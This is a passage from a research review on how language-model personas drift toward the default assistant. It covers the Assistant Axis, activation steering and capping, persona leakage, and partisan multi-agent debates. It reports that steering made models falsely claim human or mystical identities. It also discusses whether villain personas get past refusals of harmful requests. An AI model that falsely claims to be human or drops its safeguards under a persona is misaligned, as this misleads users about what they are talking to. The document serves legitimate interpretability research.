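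The average on the right uses only fully adopted roles. Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands. If the default averaged (5, 2) and three roles averaged (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 4), the average role would be (1, 2) and the axis would be (4, 0). A reply's position on this axis depends only on its first number, so replies at (4, 0) and (4, 9) are equally assistant-like despite their different second numbers.

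One could compute such a difference for any two sets of replies, so Lu and colleagues checked whether the axis matters to how the model represents characters. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the role vectors alone. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The default lay only 3% of the full range from the end of this direction, but well inside the range on the next nine. The main direction was also similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

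The researchers then compared the axis with vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen, "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible" lay toward the assistant's end of the axis, and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lay toward the other end. The axis therefore seems to capture a helpful, level-headed manner as well as the fact of being an AI.

To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis vector to the activations while the model writes. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and debugger. The models usually played these roles while still describing themselves as AI systems, but steering away from the assistant end of the axis made them adopt the roles more completely. When Qwen played an economist, it normally answered a question about its origins by naming the laboratory that developed it. With steering, it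 said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma were more likely than Qwen to invent nonhuman identities, and with very strong steering both wrote mystical, poetic prose. The questions were about the speaker's identity ("What is your name?"), so the experiment shows that steering changes who the model claims to be. It did not test whether the model answers policy questions as that person would.

Similar dimensions exist before post-training. When the researchers passed the trained Gemma's replies through its base model and repeated the analysis, they found nearly identical main directions. That test is not conclusive alone, because the base model was processing text that the trained model had written. But Lu and colleagues also had two base models complete openings such as "My job is to" while steering them toward the assistant's end of the axis. The steered models described more therapists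 and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training thus seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model could already simulate.

*Activation capping* sets a minimum position on the axis. When an activation falls below that minimum, the method adds just enough of the axis vector to bring it back up. This keeps a model close to its default assistant, so holding a persona in place would need a different limit.

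### Drift toward the default and away from it

Lu and colleagues also tracked the models' positions on the axis over conversations of up to 15 turns. The models had no persona prompt, and three other models took turns playing the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant's end. They drifted away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

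The two studies started their models at different distances from the default. A model playing Gaston starts far from the default and can move toward it, while a model without a persona starts at the default and can only stay there or move away. Once this difference is taken into account, the effects of the conversations look similar.

| Starting point | Practical tasks | Personal or self-reflective talk |
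|---|---|---|
| Assigned character | Clear drift toward the default | Weaker drift toward the default |
| Default assistant | Stays near the default | Drifts away from the default |

Practical tasks move the model toward the assistant in both rows. *The Assistant Axis* includes one conversation in which this happened to Qwen while it had an assigned role. Qwen started far from the assistant's end of the axis, moved further away when the user asked about its background, and moved closer when the user asked for explanations. After enough explanations, it was within the assistant's usual range.

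The type of message doesn't explain the whole shift, however. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of a user's message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, and concluded that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But *Persistent Personas?* used the same test questions as the latest message at every cut, and the personality scores still changed, so the earlier conversation must have had a lasting effect. The characters also moved toward the default in interviews, where nearly every message was personal.

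Part of the difference may come from whom the messages address. A question like "Where did you grow up?" gives a model playing Gaston a reason to continue as Gaston, but it can lead a model with no persona to invent a character. A model that moves away from its default also doesn't necessarily move toward a particular persona. If an emotional debate pushed a conservative agent away from the default assistant, its answers could become more dramatic without becoming more conservative.

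The two results are compatible, but nobody has yet observed both kinds of drift in one experiment. Luz de Araujo and colleagues rated text without recording activations, and Lu and colleagues did not give personality tests during their conversations.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why personas return to the default. The evidence for each is indirect, and more than one may be right.

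Post-training is the most obvious candidate explanation, since it creates the assistant. But the idea that post-training selects one character would not by itself explain why the assistant's traits appear when the model plays someone else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which this seems to happen.

Researchers wrote messages in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and then starts to announce the result, with the text ending at "came up". The model had to complete the sentence, so it was writing the user's words rather than the assistant's. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a harmful request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it consistently favored the side that led to the task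 the assistant prefers. Its base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

Marks and colleagues suggest *persona leakage* as one explanation: post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in other characters too. If so, a simulated rancher would share some of the assistant's preferences from the first answer. They also suggest other explanations, such as that the network itself acquired the preferences, or that it learned to write stories that turn out the way the assistant would prefer. Evidence from coin tosses may also not apply to opinions on issues like gun control. And the effect of post-training seems to depend on the format, because post-trained models write much like base models when the text doesn't look like a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued the request as part of a data file.

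Other results count against a simple version of this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the average persona effect in some models and weakened it in others, so it doesn't generally stop persona prompts from working. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that fine-tuning their debating agents could change the views the agents drifted toward, but this doesn't establish that ordinary post-training causes the drift.

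The pretraining data may matter more than later training. If helpful, moderate and educated voices are common in the data, a model that is unsure how a character would continue may fall back on them. The directions that Lu and colleagues found in base models fit this idea, since an assistant-like region existed before the models were trained as assistants. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others (2026) in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to a model's training text made the finished assistant behave better or worse accordingly. This is evidence that the frequency of a character in the data affects the default, but not that it draws other personas back toward the default. Testing that would require long persona conversations with base models, and neither *Persistent Personas?* nor *The Assistant Axis* includes any.

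Earlier work on what researchers called instruction drift mainly explained it by fading attention. To produce a token, a model computes how much weight to give each earlier token, and the weights add up to a fixed total. A persona prompt of 300 tokens is half of the text after the first 300 tokens of conversation, but only 0.4% of it after 75,000. The prompt's influence therefore falls unless the model keeps giving it special weight. According to Lu and colleagues, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Kenneth Li and others, 2024) found that models became much less faithful to their personas within a few turns because they gave less attention to the system prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that the study had two models talk to each other, so its results combine the effect of length with the effect of the other speaker.

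The researchers' own experiment removes the second speaker, and they consider dilution of the persona prompt a plausible cause of the drift they found. However, they did not measure attention, and length can't explain all of their results. When they compared task conversations and interviews with the same number of tokens, the personas still weakened more in the task conversations. One possible reason is the model's own earlier replies. After 50 interview questions, the text contains 50 examples of the persona Gaston talking about himself. After 50 tasks, it may contain 50 recipes and travel plans that read increasingly like the assistant's. Those replies could then cause further drift, even if attention to the persona prompt stayed constant.

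Fading attention also can't explain errors that are present from the start. GPT-6 Sol answered the Korean survey questions directly after the persona descriptions, and its answers to several of them were still close to the default.

A model may also adopt a persona only on the surface, taking on the name and voice but keeping its default behavior. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured claimed identity and behavior separately. One score, from 0 to 1, reflects how firmly the model claims to be the character, including when the user asks it to step out of the role. The other reflects how much the character changes the model's behavior on questions about values, mostly through how readily it gives harmful answers. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B with four characters: Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie.

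Most combinations of model, character and method scored high on identity but low on changed behavior, and none showed the opposite pattern. After reading 32 examples of Voldemort's biographical details, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but still refused a harmful request in the assistant's usual words. A two-sentence system prompt changed its behavior much more. With a system prompt, Llama's identity score was 0.96, while Claude's was 0.35. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's training of Claude's character may explain its resistance, which would make shallow adoption partly a result of post-training rather than a separate cause.

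The behavior score is limited evidence about opinions. A model playing Marie Curie scored close to zero however fully it adopted the persona, because she gives it no reason to do harm. A model that refuses harmful requests as Voldemort might still follow a conservative persona faithfully on taxes, since its safeguards don't block such opinions. Berczi and colleagues describe the work as unfinished. Most scores rest on eight samples per question, and some depended heavily on wording. In one test, replacing a leading question with an open one lowered the score from 0.80 to 0. The safer conclusion is that a model can keep a persona's voice without behaving as the persona would, so an agent that still talks like a rancher in the final round of a debate may no longer be giving a rancher's answers.

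The explanations lead to different expectations, which researchers could test by giving the same personas to a base model and its trained version:

| Possible cause | First answer | Later answers | Same persona in a base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Already shifted | Still shifted, not necessarily further | Little shift toward the assistant |
| Common voices in the training data | Already shifted | Still shifted, not necessarily further | A shift toward those voices |
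| Fading attention | Close to the target | Shift grows with length | Shift grows, toward the base model's own default |
| Superficial adoption | Right voice, default answers | The voice may fade as well | Depends on how the model took on the persona |

The results from single answers fit explanations based on post-training, common voices in the training data or superficial adoption of the persona better than they fit fading attention. The growth of the drift over 102 rounds fits fading attention or the build-up of assistant-like replies. A combination seems most likely. Post-training and the training data could determine where the default lies and how strong it is, and a long conversation could weaken whatever was keeping the model away from it.

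### The axis and political opinions

None of the cited studies links the Assistant Axis to political opinions, and movement toward the assistant's end of the axis could be independent of changes in opinion. A Republican agent's ratings could approach the default in a debate while the agent keeps a rancher's voice and position on the axis. The agent could also start to sound like the assistant while still opposing climate policy.

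In the trait comparisons for Gemma, "moderate" was among the traits most similar to the default assistant, and "zealous" was among the least similar. If a model represents strong partisans as zealous, their views may be harder to sustain when its internal state is close to the default assistant's. This is weak evidence, because both words describe temperament as much as politics and the comparison did not involve any political questions.

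Work on political personas has mostly studied models' answers rather than their activations. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used 8values, a questionnaire that scores economic, diplomatic, governmental and social views separately. Political framings moved the models' answers far less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three. In one part of the study, seven models answered as four detailed characters, such as an authoritarian leftist called "The Vanguard Collectivist". Researchers could combine a test like this with the activation measurements of Lu and colleagues to check whether personas closer to the assistant's end also give answers closer to the default.

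Steering would be a stronger test, because it changes the position on the axis directly. If steering a conservative persona away from the assistant brought its answers closer to those of surveyed conservatives, the axis would be at least partly responsible for the error. If only the persona's style changed, researchers would need to look elsewhere in the network for the default opinions. The steering would have to be mild, because strong steering can make a persona answer in mystical verse, which can't be compared with survey answers.

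## Debates between agents with opposed personas

In a debate, an agent reads other agents' arguments as well as its own earlier replies, so it has more reasons to change its answers than a persona in an interview does. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the agents' answers shift toward the model's default views. They chose the four topics on which Republicans and Democrats disagreed most in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of national problems: climate change, gun violence, racism and illegal immigration.

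The researchers had the model write backstories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat agents, and told it each party's position on all four topics. The target here is therefore the view written into the prompt. The agents took turns speaking, starting with one chosen at random, and each saw its own backstory, the topic and the conversation so far. After each cycle of turns, the agents gave 0-to-10 ratings that were kept out of the conversation, so no agent saw another's ratings or its own earlier ones. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different agents and averaged the results.

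The debates used GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, all 2023 models that are long out of date. In the GPT-3.5 debates on climate change, gun violence and racism, the default agent ("You are an American") gave ratings close to the Democrat's, and the Republican moved a long way toward both. On illegal immigration, the default agent favored neither party, and both partisans moved toward the middle. The partisans' average ratings never crossed the default agent's. With Mistral, only the partisan who started far from the default agent moved.

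Most of the movement came in the first cycle, and the ratings changed little after the third. Each agent speaks only once in the first cycle, so fading attention to the persona prompt is unlikely to explain the movement.

When Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent, the partisans still moved toward the ratings it had given in the other debates, so its arguments can't be the only cause of the movement. Republicans who debated only other Republicans also drifted toward the default, with or without a default agent present, and Democrats in same-party groups moved toward it too. Like-minded groups of people seem to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in which Labour and Conservative supporters in England discussed government policy, and the like-minded groups became more polarized.

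In one published transcript, a Republican agent called Andrew begins a climate debate by warning that the proposed solutions would cripple the economy. By his last turn, he is open to a solution that balances both sides, though he still considers illegal immigration more urgent. A person could make that concession out of politeness without changing their mind, so the private ratings are better evidence than the speeches.

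### Changing the default by fine-tuning

To test whether the model's default view causes the movement, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed that view and repeated the debates with the original backstories. To change the default, they first wrote 10 neutrally worded questions about US politics and had the model write 90 more. A Republican agent answered each question 20 times, producing 2,000 examples. The researchers then trained Mistral 7B to predict the text of these answers. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

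After this training, all three agents' ratings fell for climate change, gun violence and racism, and rose for illegal immigration. Training on a Democrat agent's answers moved the ratings in the opposite direction or left them almost unchanged.

The table gives the default agent's rating at the end of the racism debate for several versions of the model. It also gives their scores on two standard tests, HellaSwag, which tests common-sense inference, and MMLU, which tests knowledge and problem-solving in many subjects. "Rank" is the number of weights that the training could adjust. For the last row, the researchers used preference training, which taught the model to prefer the Republican agent's answers to a Democrat's.

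| Version of Mistral 7B | Racism rating (0–10) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 83.6 | 59.0 |
| Text prediction, rank 16 | 5.1 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| Text prediction, rank 64 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 56.3 |
| Text prediction, rank 128 | 2.5 | 79.7 | 54.3 |
| Text prediction, rank 256 | 1.9 | 73.8 | 48.6 |
| Preference training, rank 8 | 0.4 | 81.4 | 57.0 |

When training used text prediction alone, larger changes in the model's default views came with larger losses of general ability. Preference training changed the default views most but lowered each test score by only about two points. The repeated debates used the rank 256 version, which lost the most ability, so some of the change in the agents' behavior could come from that loss.

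The experiment shows that a model's weights affect its agents' final ratings even when their prompts stay the same. It does not show that agents are drawn toward the model's default view during a debate, because all three agents ran on the retrained model and the training changed each of them directly. Suppose a Republican agent originally starts at 4 and ends at 6, with a default of 8. After retraining, the default is 2, and the agent starts at 2 and stays there. Its final rating has fallen by 4 points, even though it didn't move during the debate. One of the ten original training questions also asked for the agent's views on racial inequality and systemic racism, so the model was trained to give a Republican answer to a question very close to the debate topic.

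A stricter test would match agents by their starting ratings and check whether they move in different directions on the two models. Researchers could also run the partisans on the original model and only the default agent on the retrained one, to measure how much the default agent's participation influences the others.

### Convergence on accurate answers

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal et al., 2023) reports a similar convergence but describes it as a bias toward accurate information. The main experiments used ten GPT-3.5 agents, each with a persona that included a name, politics, an occupation and an initial belief. At each of 100 steps, one randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A separate model scored the reaction from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

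The 15 topics all had known answers, such as whether global warming is real or whether the sky is blue on a sunny day. The researchers presented each topic once as a true claim and once as a false one. The agents' initial opinions covered the whole scale evenly and averaged 0. By the end, opinions averaged −1.33 for false claims and +0.52 for true ones, and their standard deviation had fallen from 1.49 to 0.60 for false claims and 0.66 for true ones.

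The agents rejected false claims more firmly than they accepted true ones. The average for true claims isn't clearly above zero, since its standard error is 0.31. The results could combine a tendency toward the truth, of about 0.93 points, with a general tendency to disagree, of about 0.41. Chuang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the model more to refute false information than to endorse true information.

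The wording of the claim mattered a great deal when every agent began with the same mistaken belief. In one run, all ten agents strongly agreed that global warming was a hoax, and the average opinion fell from +2 to −1.3, so the group ended up rejecting the hoax theory. In another, all ten strongly disagreed that global warming was real, which is much the same belief, but the average rose only from −2 to −1.2, so the group still denied global warming. Chuang and colleagues consider the bias toward the truth robust to the agents' starting opinions, but judging by these two runs, it appears to depend on how the claim is phrased.

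When agents debate a settled fact, moving toward the truth usually looks the same as moving toward the model's default view, because the default is usually true. The two explanations differ when the default is wrong or the question has no factual answer. How serious a problem racism is depends partly on values, so a bias toward accuracy can't fully explain Taubenfeld and colleagues' results. Their retrained agents also took climate change less seriously, which a bias toward accuracy would not predict. Movement toward the default explains more cases, although the climate result comes from the experiment in which training changed every agent directly.

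Chuang and colleagues' controls also suggest that agents shift toward the model's default view. Agents that gave their opinion ten times without reading anyone else's tweets tended toward the truth, and so did the model with no persona. Persuasion by other agents therefore can't explain all of the shift.

Instructing agents to believe only information that supported their existing views preserved much of their disagreement. The final standard deviation of their opinions was 1.52 for true claims, about the same as at the start, and 1.24 for false ones. The agents still tended to reject false claims, with an average opinion of −0.90.

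### The same debates with newer models

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the partisan debates with Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Newer models have since replaced these too. The researchers dropped racism as a topic, added abortion, and asked more specific questions, such as whether a city should allow a factory that would create jobs but increase carbon emissions. The Republican and Democrat agents tried to win over a neutral agent over ten rounds, with opening and closing statements. Mistral 7B then scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position.

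Republican agents usually moved toward the Democrats' position, while the Democrat and neutral agents stayed near their starting points. The neutral agents were generally closer to the Democrats, so the pattern fits a shift toward the models' default views. One exception was the Llama 3.2 debates on gun violence, where the Republican agent at first became more favorable to gun control but then opposed it more strongly than before. Some models provided little evidence of movement in either direction. DeepSeek-R1's agents had similar scores whatever their party, and the Gemma and Qwen agents often repeated the same arguments.

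When GPT ran the neutral and Democrat agents and Llama ran the Republican, the neutral agent's position was about the same as when it shared a model with the Republican. Agents therefore don't seem to favor arguments written by their own model.

Telling the agents that the debate was about to end had a large effect on the Republicans. Bandaru and colleagues measured how an agent's last statement compared with its earlier ones:

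R = (middle average − final score) / (middle average − opening score)

R is 1 if the agent returns to its opening position and negative if it moves further from it. Republican agents averaged −2.18 when they knew they were giving a closing statement and −0.03 when they didn't. If a Republican agent's opening statement scored 2 and its middle statements averaged 3, its final scores would be about 5.2 and 3.0 respectively. Averages of R can be misleading because R becomes very large when the opening and middle scores are almost equal. The researchers think the models revert to Democrat-leaning views from their training data. Closing statements also tend to be conciliatory, but the Democrat agents averaged only 0.09, so they made no comparable concession.

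The results for same-party groups were less consistent than those of Taubenfeld and colleagues. Pairs of agents from the same party did not become more extreme on their own, but some did when a neutral agent joined them. Two Republicans moved further from the midpoint of the scale on illegal immigration, and two Democrats did so on gun violence and abortion. A Democrat-leaning default could explain the Democrats' shifts, but not the Republicans'. The researchers tested these groups only on Llama 3.2.

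In the pairs without a neutral agent, one of the two Republicans often abandoned its persona and argued the other side. The model may do this because debates usually have two sides, and such a switch would make the group look more moderate. This explanation is less likely for the earlier results, because Taubenfeld and colleagues found no significant difference when they called the debate a "conversation" instead.

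### National personas and conformity

Conformity to the group can change a debater's answers, and it may change public answers more than private ones. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, separated the two by questioning GPT-3.5 agents alone before and after a discussion. The agents had national personas and answered questions about international relations from cross-national surveys. The researchers kept only agents whose first answers fit their country's survey answers, then put them in groups of five and told them either to debate or to collaborate.

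Many agents changed their private answers after a debate, and more did so when the group had been more divided.

| Initial split in the group | Agents considered | Changed their private answer after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | Everyone | 29% |
| Four against one | The lone dissenter | 53% |
| Four against one | The majority | 46% |
| Five different answers | Everyone | 81% |

Conformity explains some of these changes, since agents who changed their answer often adopted the group's final decision. It doesn't explain why almost half of the majority changed, or why 29% did so in groups that had started unanimous. Some of these agents may simply have been inconsistent, like the Korean survey agents that changed their answers when Jang and colleagues asked them again. In Baltaji and colleagues' debates, 15.6% of the final answers had not appeared in any agent's first answer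 or in the debate, compared with 8.9% for collaboration.

The group's decision often followed the opinion of the agent that spoke first. That agent sometimes changed its opinion before anyone else had spoken, when it knew only the others' nationalities. Baltaji and colleagues call this conformity to perceived peer pressure. They also suggest a simpler mechanism, which is that mentioning the other nationalities in the prompt makes the views associated with them more likely.

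Some agents took on a different nationality. In 3.12% of debate messages, an agent introduced itself as coming from a country that didn't fit its persona, often just after another agent had mentioned that country. In collaborative discussions, the rate was only 0.26%. The debaters switched more often despite explicit instructions to stand firm and keep their personas. The researchers counted only explicit introductions, so the true rates may be higher.

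Baltaji and colleagues did not compare these changes with the answers of a model without a persona, so the changes may not be shifts toward the default. But some agents gave an opinion during the discussion that differed from both their private answers. Bandaru and colleagues scored only public statements, so part of the movement they observed could be this kind of temporary agreement.

### Whose opinions agents accept

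In ordinary debates, agents with different personas also make different arguments, so Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, kept the arguments the same and changed only the persona label. Their agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest version, one agent had a gender or race persona and the other had none. The two began with conflicting prewritten responses to one of 455 graduate-level science questions or one of 854 claims about political, ethical and social issues.

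The researchers measured a persona's *trustworthiness* as the percentage of cases in which the agent with no persona adopted its position, and its *insistence* as the percentage in which the persona kept its position. On average, the most and least trusted personas differed by 6.7 percentage points, and the most and least insistent by 4.7. The largest difference in trust was 12.9 points, between race personas on Gemini 1.5 Pro in the persuasion task. Personas of men and White people tended to be less persuasive and to give up their positions more easily. When both agents had personas, each was more likely to accept the other's opinion if they shared a persona.

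The same text had a different effect under a different label, so agents respond to more than the quality of an argument. The effects were modest, and the experiment did not include political parties. If agents' preference for their own group extends to parties, a Republican agent should be less willing to accept a Democrat's view, which would slow the convergence.

Personality also affects how readily agents agree. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 detailed personas and 131 moral dilemmas about relationships. The agents rated who was to blame from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others involved). The researchers chose dilemmas on which people's ratings averaged 3. In GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, every group of personas blamed the narrator more than people did, and so did each model without a persona. Without a persona, GPT-4o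 averaged 2.86, which is so close to the human average that w would be unreliable here, as it was for housing in the Korean survey.

When two agents disagreed, they then debated for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas and those with high openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness agreed most often. Authoritarian personas agreed less often and took longer. An agent described as agreeable ought to agree more, so some convergence comes from portraying the persona correctly. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the pairs settled on the model's default view, because two agents can agree on any answer.

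### Explanations for the convergence

If agents only conformed to their peers, each would move toward the average of the others' ratings. Suppose a Republican starts at 3, a Democrat at 9 and the default agent at 8, and each moves 20% of the way toward the average of the other two in every cycle. After one cycle, their ratings are 4.1, 8.3 and 7.6. If they continue, all three end at 6.7. The default agent would therefore move too if all three conformed equally, but Taubenfeld and colleagues' default agent hardly moved. The Republican would move furthest because both other agents disagree with it, so part of its shift could still be conformity to the majority.

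Same-party groups are a harder case for this explanation. Two Republicans who start at 2 and 4 can average their views to 3, but averaging can't move either of them above 4. If both end at 5, something else must have moved them. Taubenfeld and colleagues report group averages rather than the range within each pair, so their results don't show how often agents moved outside their starting range.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran this kind of test on a medical task. Three agents without personas diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, giving probabilities for several diseases. Over five further rounds, each agent saw its own last answer and that of one neighbor. The researchers modeled each change as the sum of two pulls:

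new answer = old answer + α × (neighbor's answer − old answer) + β × (anchor − old answer)

The anchor is a hidden belief estimated from the agents' answers. Suppose an agent and its neighbor both give COVID a probability of 0.60, the agent's anchor is 0.90 and β is 0.34. Conformity has no effect because the two agree, but the anchor raises the agent's next answer to 0.70. With β = 0, the agents' answers always stay within the range of their initial answers.

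For Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's initial answer in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers fitted the equation to some runs and used it to predict another. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in the changes, compared with about 5% for simpler equations without a hidden anchor. It did no better than the simpler equations for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. Conformity, with or without a pull toward the agent's own first answer, describes gpt-oss better.

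This is evidence that agents running one of the three models were pulled toward something other than their neighbors' answers. That may not have been the model's default, because the agents had no personas. Their first answers were already the default answers, and Llama's agents moved past them. Pokharel and Dantu also caution that they inferred the anchor from the outputs and did not find it inside the network. Llama's agents may instead have become more confident because another agent agreed with them, as two doctors might after reaching the same diagnosis separately.

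A trained preference for compromise would explain only some of these results. It would explain why Andrew ends by seeking balance, and why both partisans moved toward the middle on illegal immigration. Post-training could produce such a preference if raters like an assistant that acknowledges their point of view. But an agent with only that preference would compromise whichever side it was on. Democrats stayed where they were in most of Bandaru and colleagues' debates, and with Mistral only the partisan furthest from the default agent moved. The preference could still add to the shift toward the model's default if agents concede mainly when the other side's position is close to that default.

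Agents may also change their minds because they read better arguments. On climate change, the evidence favors the view that the problem is serious, so a reasonable Republican might move toward that view after hearing it. People in deliberative polls can also change their views for good reasons, so movement toward the default isn't always an error. But several results suggest that arguments are not the whole cause. Chuang and colleagues' agents moved without reading any arguments, Taubenfeld and colleagues' Republican agents moved without an opponent, and persona labels changed the effect of identical text in *From Single to Societal*. In the medical task, answers changed most in Llama, which reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models. The difference is only four runs out of 30 per model, but it gives no sign that larger changes came from better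 reasoning.

The model's default view is the best single explanation for the asymmetry between the parties, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the arguments. One model usually writes both sides, and it may argue more convincingly for the position it already favors. Having an agent speak for the same number of rounds while seeing only its own turns would remove the other agents' influence, though the agent could still persuade itself.

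## Comparisons with solitary agents and real deliberative polls

To measure how much agents in a debate respond to each other, Jang and colleagues also had them speak alone for the same number of rounds. They first used the Korean personas from their survey, then agents built from the records of people surveyed for a real deliberative poll.

### Debates and sealed monologues

Each simulated room held six agents, three on each side of a policy question according to their own survey answers. The agents spoke once per round for three rounds, in random order, and read the whole transcript before each speech. Before the debate and after every round, each agent chose between the two positions in a private answer that never entered the transcript. The researchers tested six models. They used only seven of the eight survey questions with GPT-6 Sol because too few of its personas had opposed flexible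 work to fill balanced rooms.

In one control, the *sealed monologue*, the same agents spoke for three rounds but saw only their own earlier turns. In another, the *re-ask*, they answered the survey again without speaking.

In the debates, between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. A room that starts split three against three needs exactly three changes to become unanimous, so a figure near 50% usually means that all six agents ended up on one side. The table shows how many of the six agents in GPT-6 Sol's rooms supported the first-named position after three rounds. The last three columns convert survey percentages to the same scale.

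| Question | Debate | Monologue | Persona survey | No persona | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Adaptation over energy transition | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Renewables over recycling | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Childcare over better curriculum | 5.6 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
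| Tax benefits over cash | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Home loans over provisions for young families | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The monologues ended with almost the same result as the debates. In five of the six models, the average difference was reliably smaller than half an agent. In the sixth, Qwen 3.8 Flash, it was probably below 0.7 of an agent. Most of the movement therefore doesn't require other agents' arguments.

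Debate could change individual rooms without changing the average, for example by adding one supporter of a position in one room and removing one in another. To check for this, Jang and colleagues ran the monologues twice and compared individual rooms. For GPT-6 Sol, the difference between debates and monologues was 0.32 agents per room larger than the difference between the two sets of monologues. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, where it was 1.2 agents per room. That was the only question on which GPT-6 Sol's personas had been fairly evenly divided in the survey, so other speakers may have more influence when the model has no strong tendency of its own.

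Random changes in the agents' answers don't explain the result either. Asking again changed 16% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, but the rooms stayed close to three against three. Something about producing speeches moved the agents in one direction.

The way the researchers filled the rooms may have made this easier. Only 19 of GPT-6 Sol's 640 personas, about 3%, had put the energy transition before adaptation. These 19 filled half the seats in every balanced room on that question, and an answer that is rare for a model may be easy to change. But the average gap between debates and monologues stayed below half an agent in all six models when the researchers left out questions where fewer than 30 personas had given the rarer answer.

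The starting mix usually had little effect on the outcome. On six of the seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's rooms reached similar results whether all six agents began on one side, all six began on the other, or they were evenly split. With GPT-6 Luna, six agents who began by preferring a better curriculum all ended up preferring childcare services. Conformity can't explain this change, because none of them held that view at the start. The starting mix mattered in some cases, such as climate technology.

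### Where the rooms end up

The debates didn't always end near the model's default. On environmental priority, childcare and tax benefits, GPT-6 Sol's rooms ended close to the answer the model gives without a persona, but most of its personas had already given that answer in the survey. On the two climate questions, most personas had started on the opposite side from the default, and the debates ended on the personas' side, with nearly every agent for adaptation and three-quarters for recycling. On all seven questions, the rooms ended on the side that most personas had chosen before the debates.

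That pattern didn't hold for GPT-4.1-mini. Without a persona, it never chose easier home loans, and only 23% of its personas did. Yet an average of 3.9 of the six agents in its balanced rooms ended up favoring easier loans. One explanation that fits both models is that agents move toward the position the model tends to argue for when given a Korean citizen's profile, which can be the model's default or the opposite. The return to the default that Taubenfeld and colleagues saw in their partisan debates therefore looks less general than their results suggested.

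### Restating the starting position

The agents in these debates had no record of their first answer, because their profiles contained no position on the question and the researchers kept the survey separate from the discussion. An agent that seems to change sides may therefore just be answering the question from scratch with more text in its context, whereas people usually remember what they thought an hour ago.

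To supply that memory, Jang and colleagues added one line stating which side the agent supported, only in the prompt for the first speech in round 1. The share of GPT-6 Sol agents that changed side fell from 48% to 0%. It fell in every other model too, from 40% to 1% in GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 11% in Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking the agents to argue for their side in an opening speech had a similar effect.

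The agents kept positions assigned to them almost as firmly as their own. When the researchers assigned sides using probabilities based on the public's answers and restated each agent's position in the prompt, only 1% of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides, although 27% of Claude Haiku 5.5's still did. An agent that keeps its side under this prompt is therefore not necessarily portraying its persona well.

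Most of the effect seems to come from the agent's own speeches. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, agents argued for an assigned side at the start, and none had left it by the end. Hiding an ally's speeches from the text shown with the private survey changed nothing, but hiding the agent's own speeches brought movement back to 47%. The agents may be trying to stay consistent, persuading themselves by giving reasons, or treating the stated position as an instruction. The experiments don't show which.

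### Why discourse scores miss the problem

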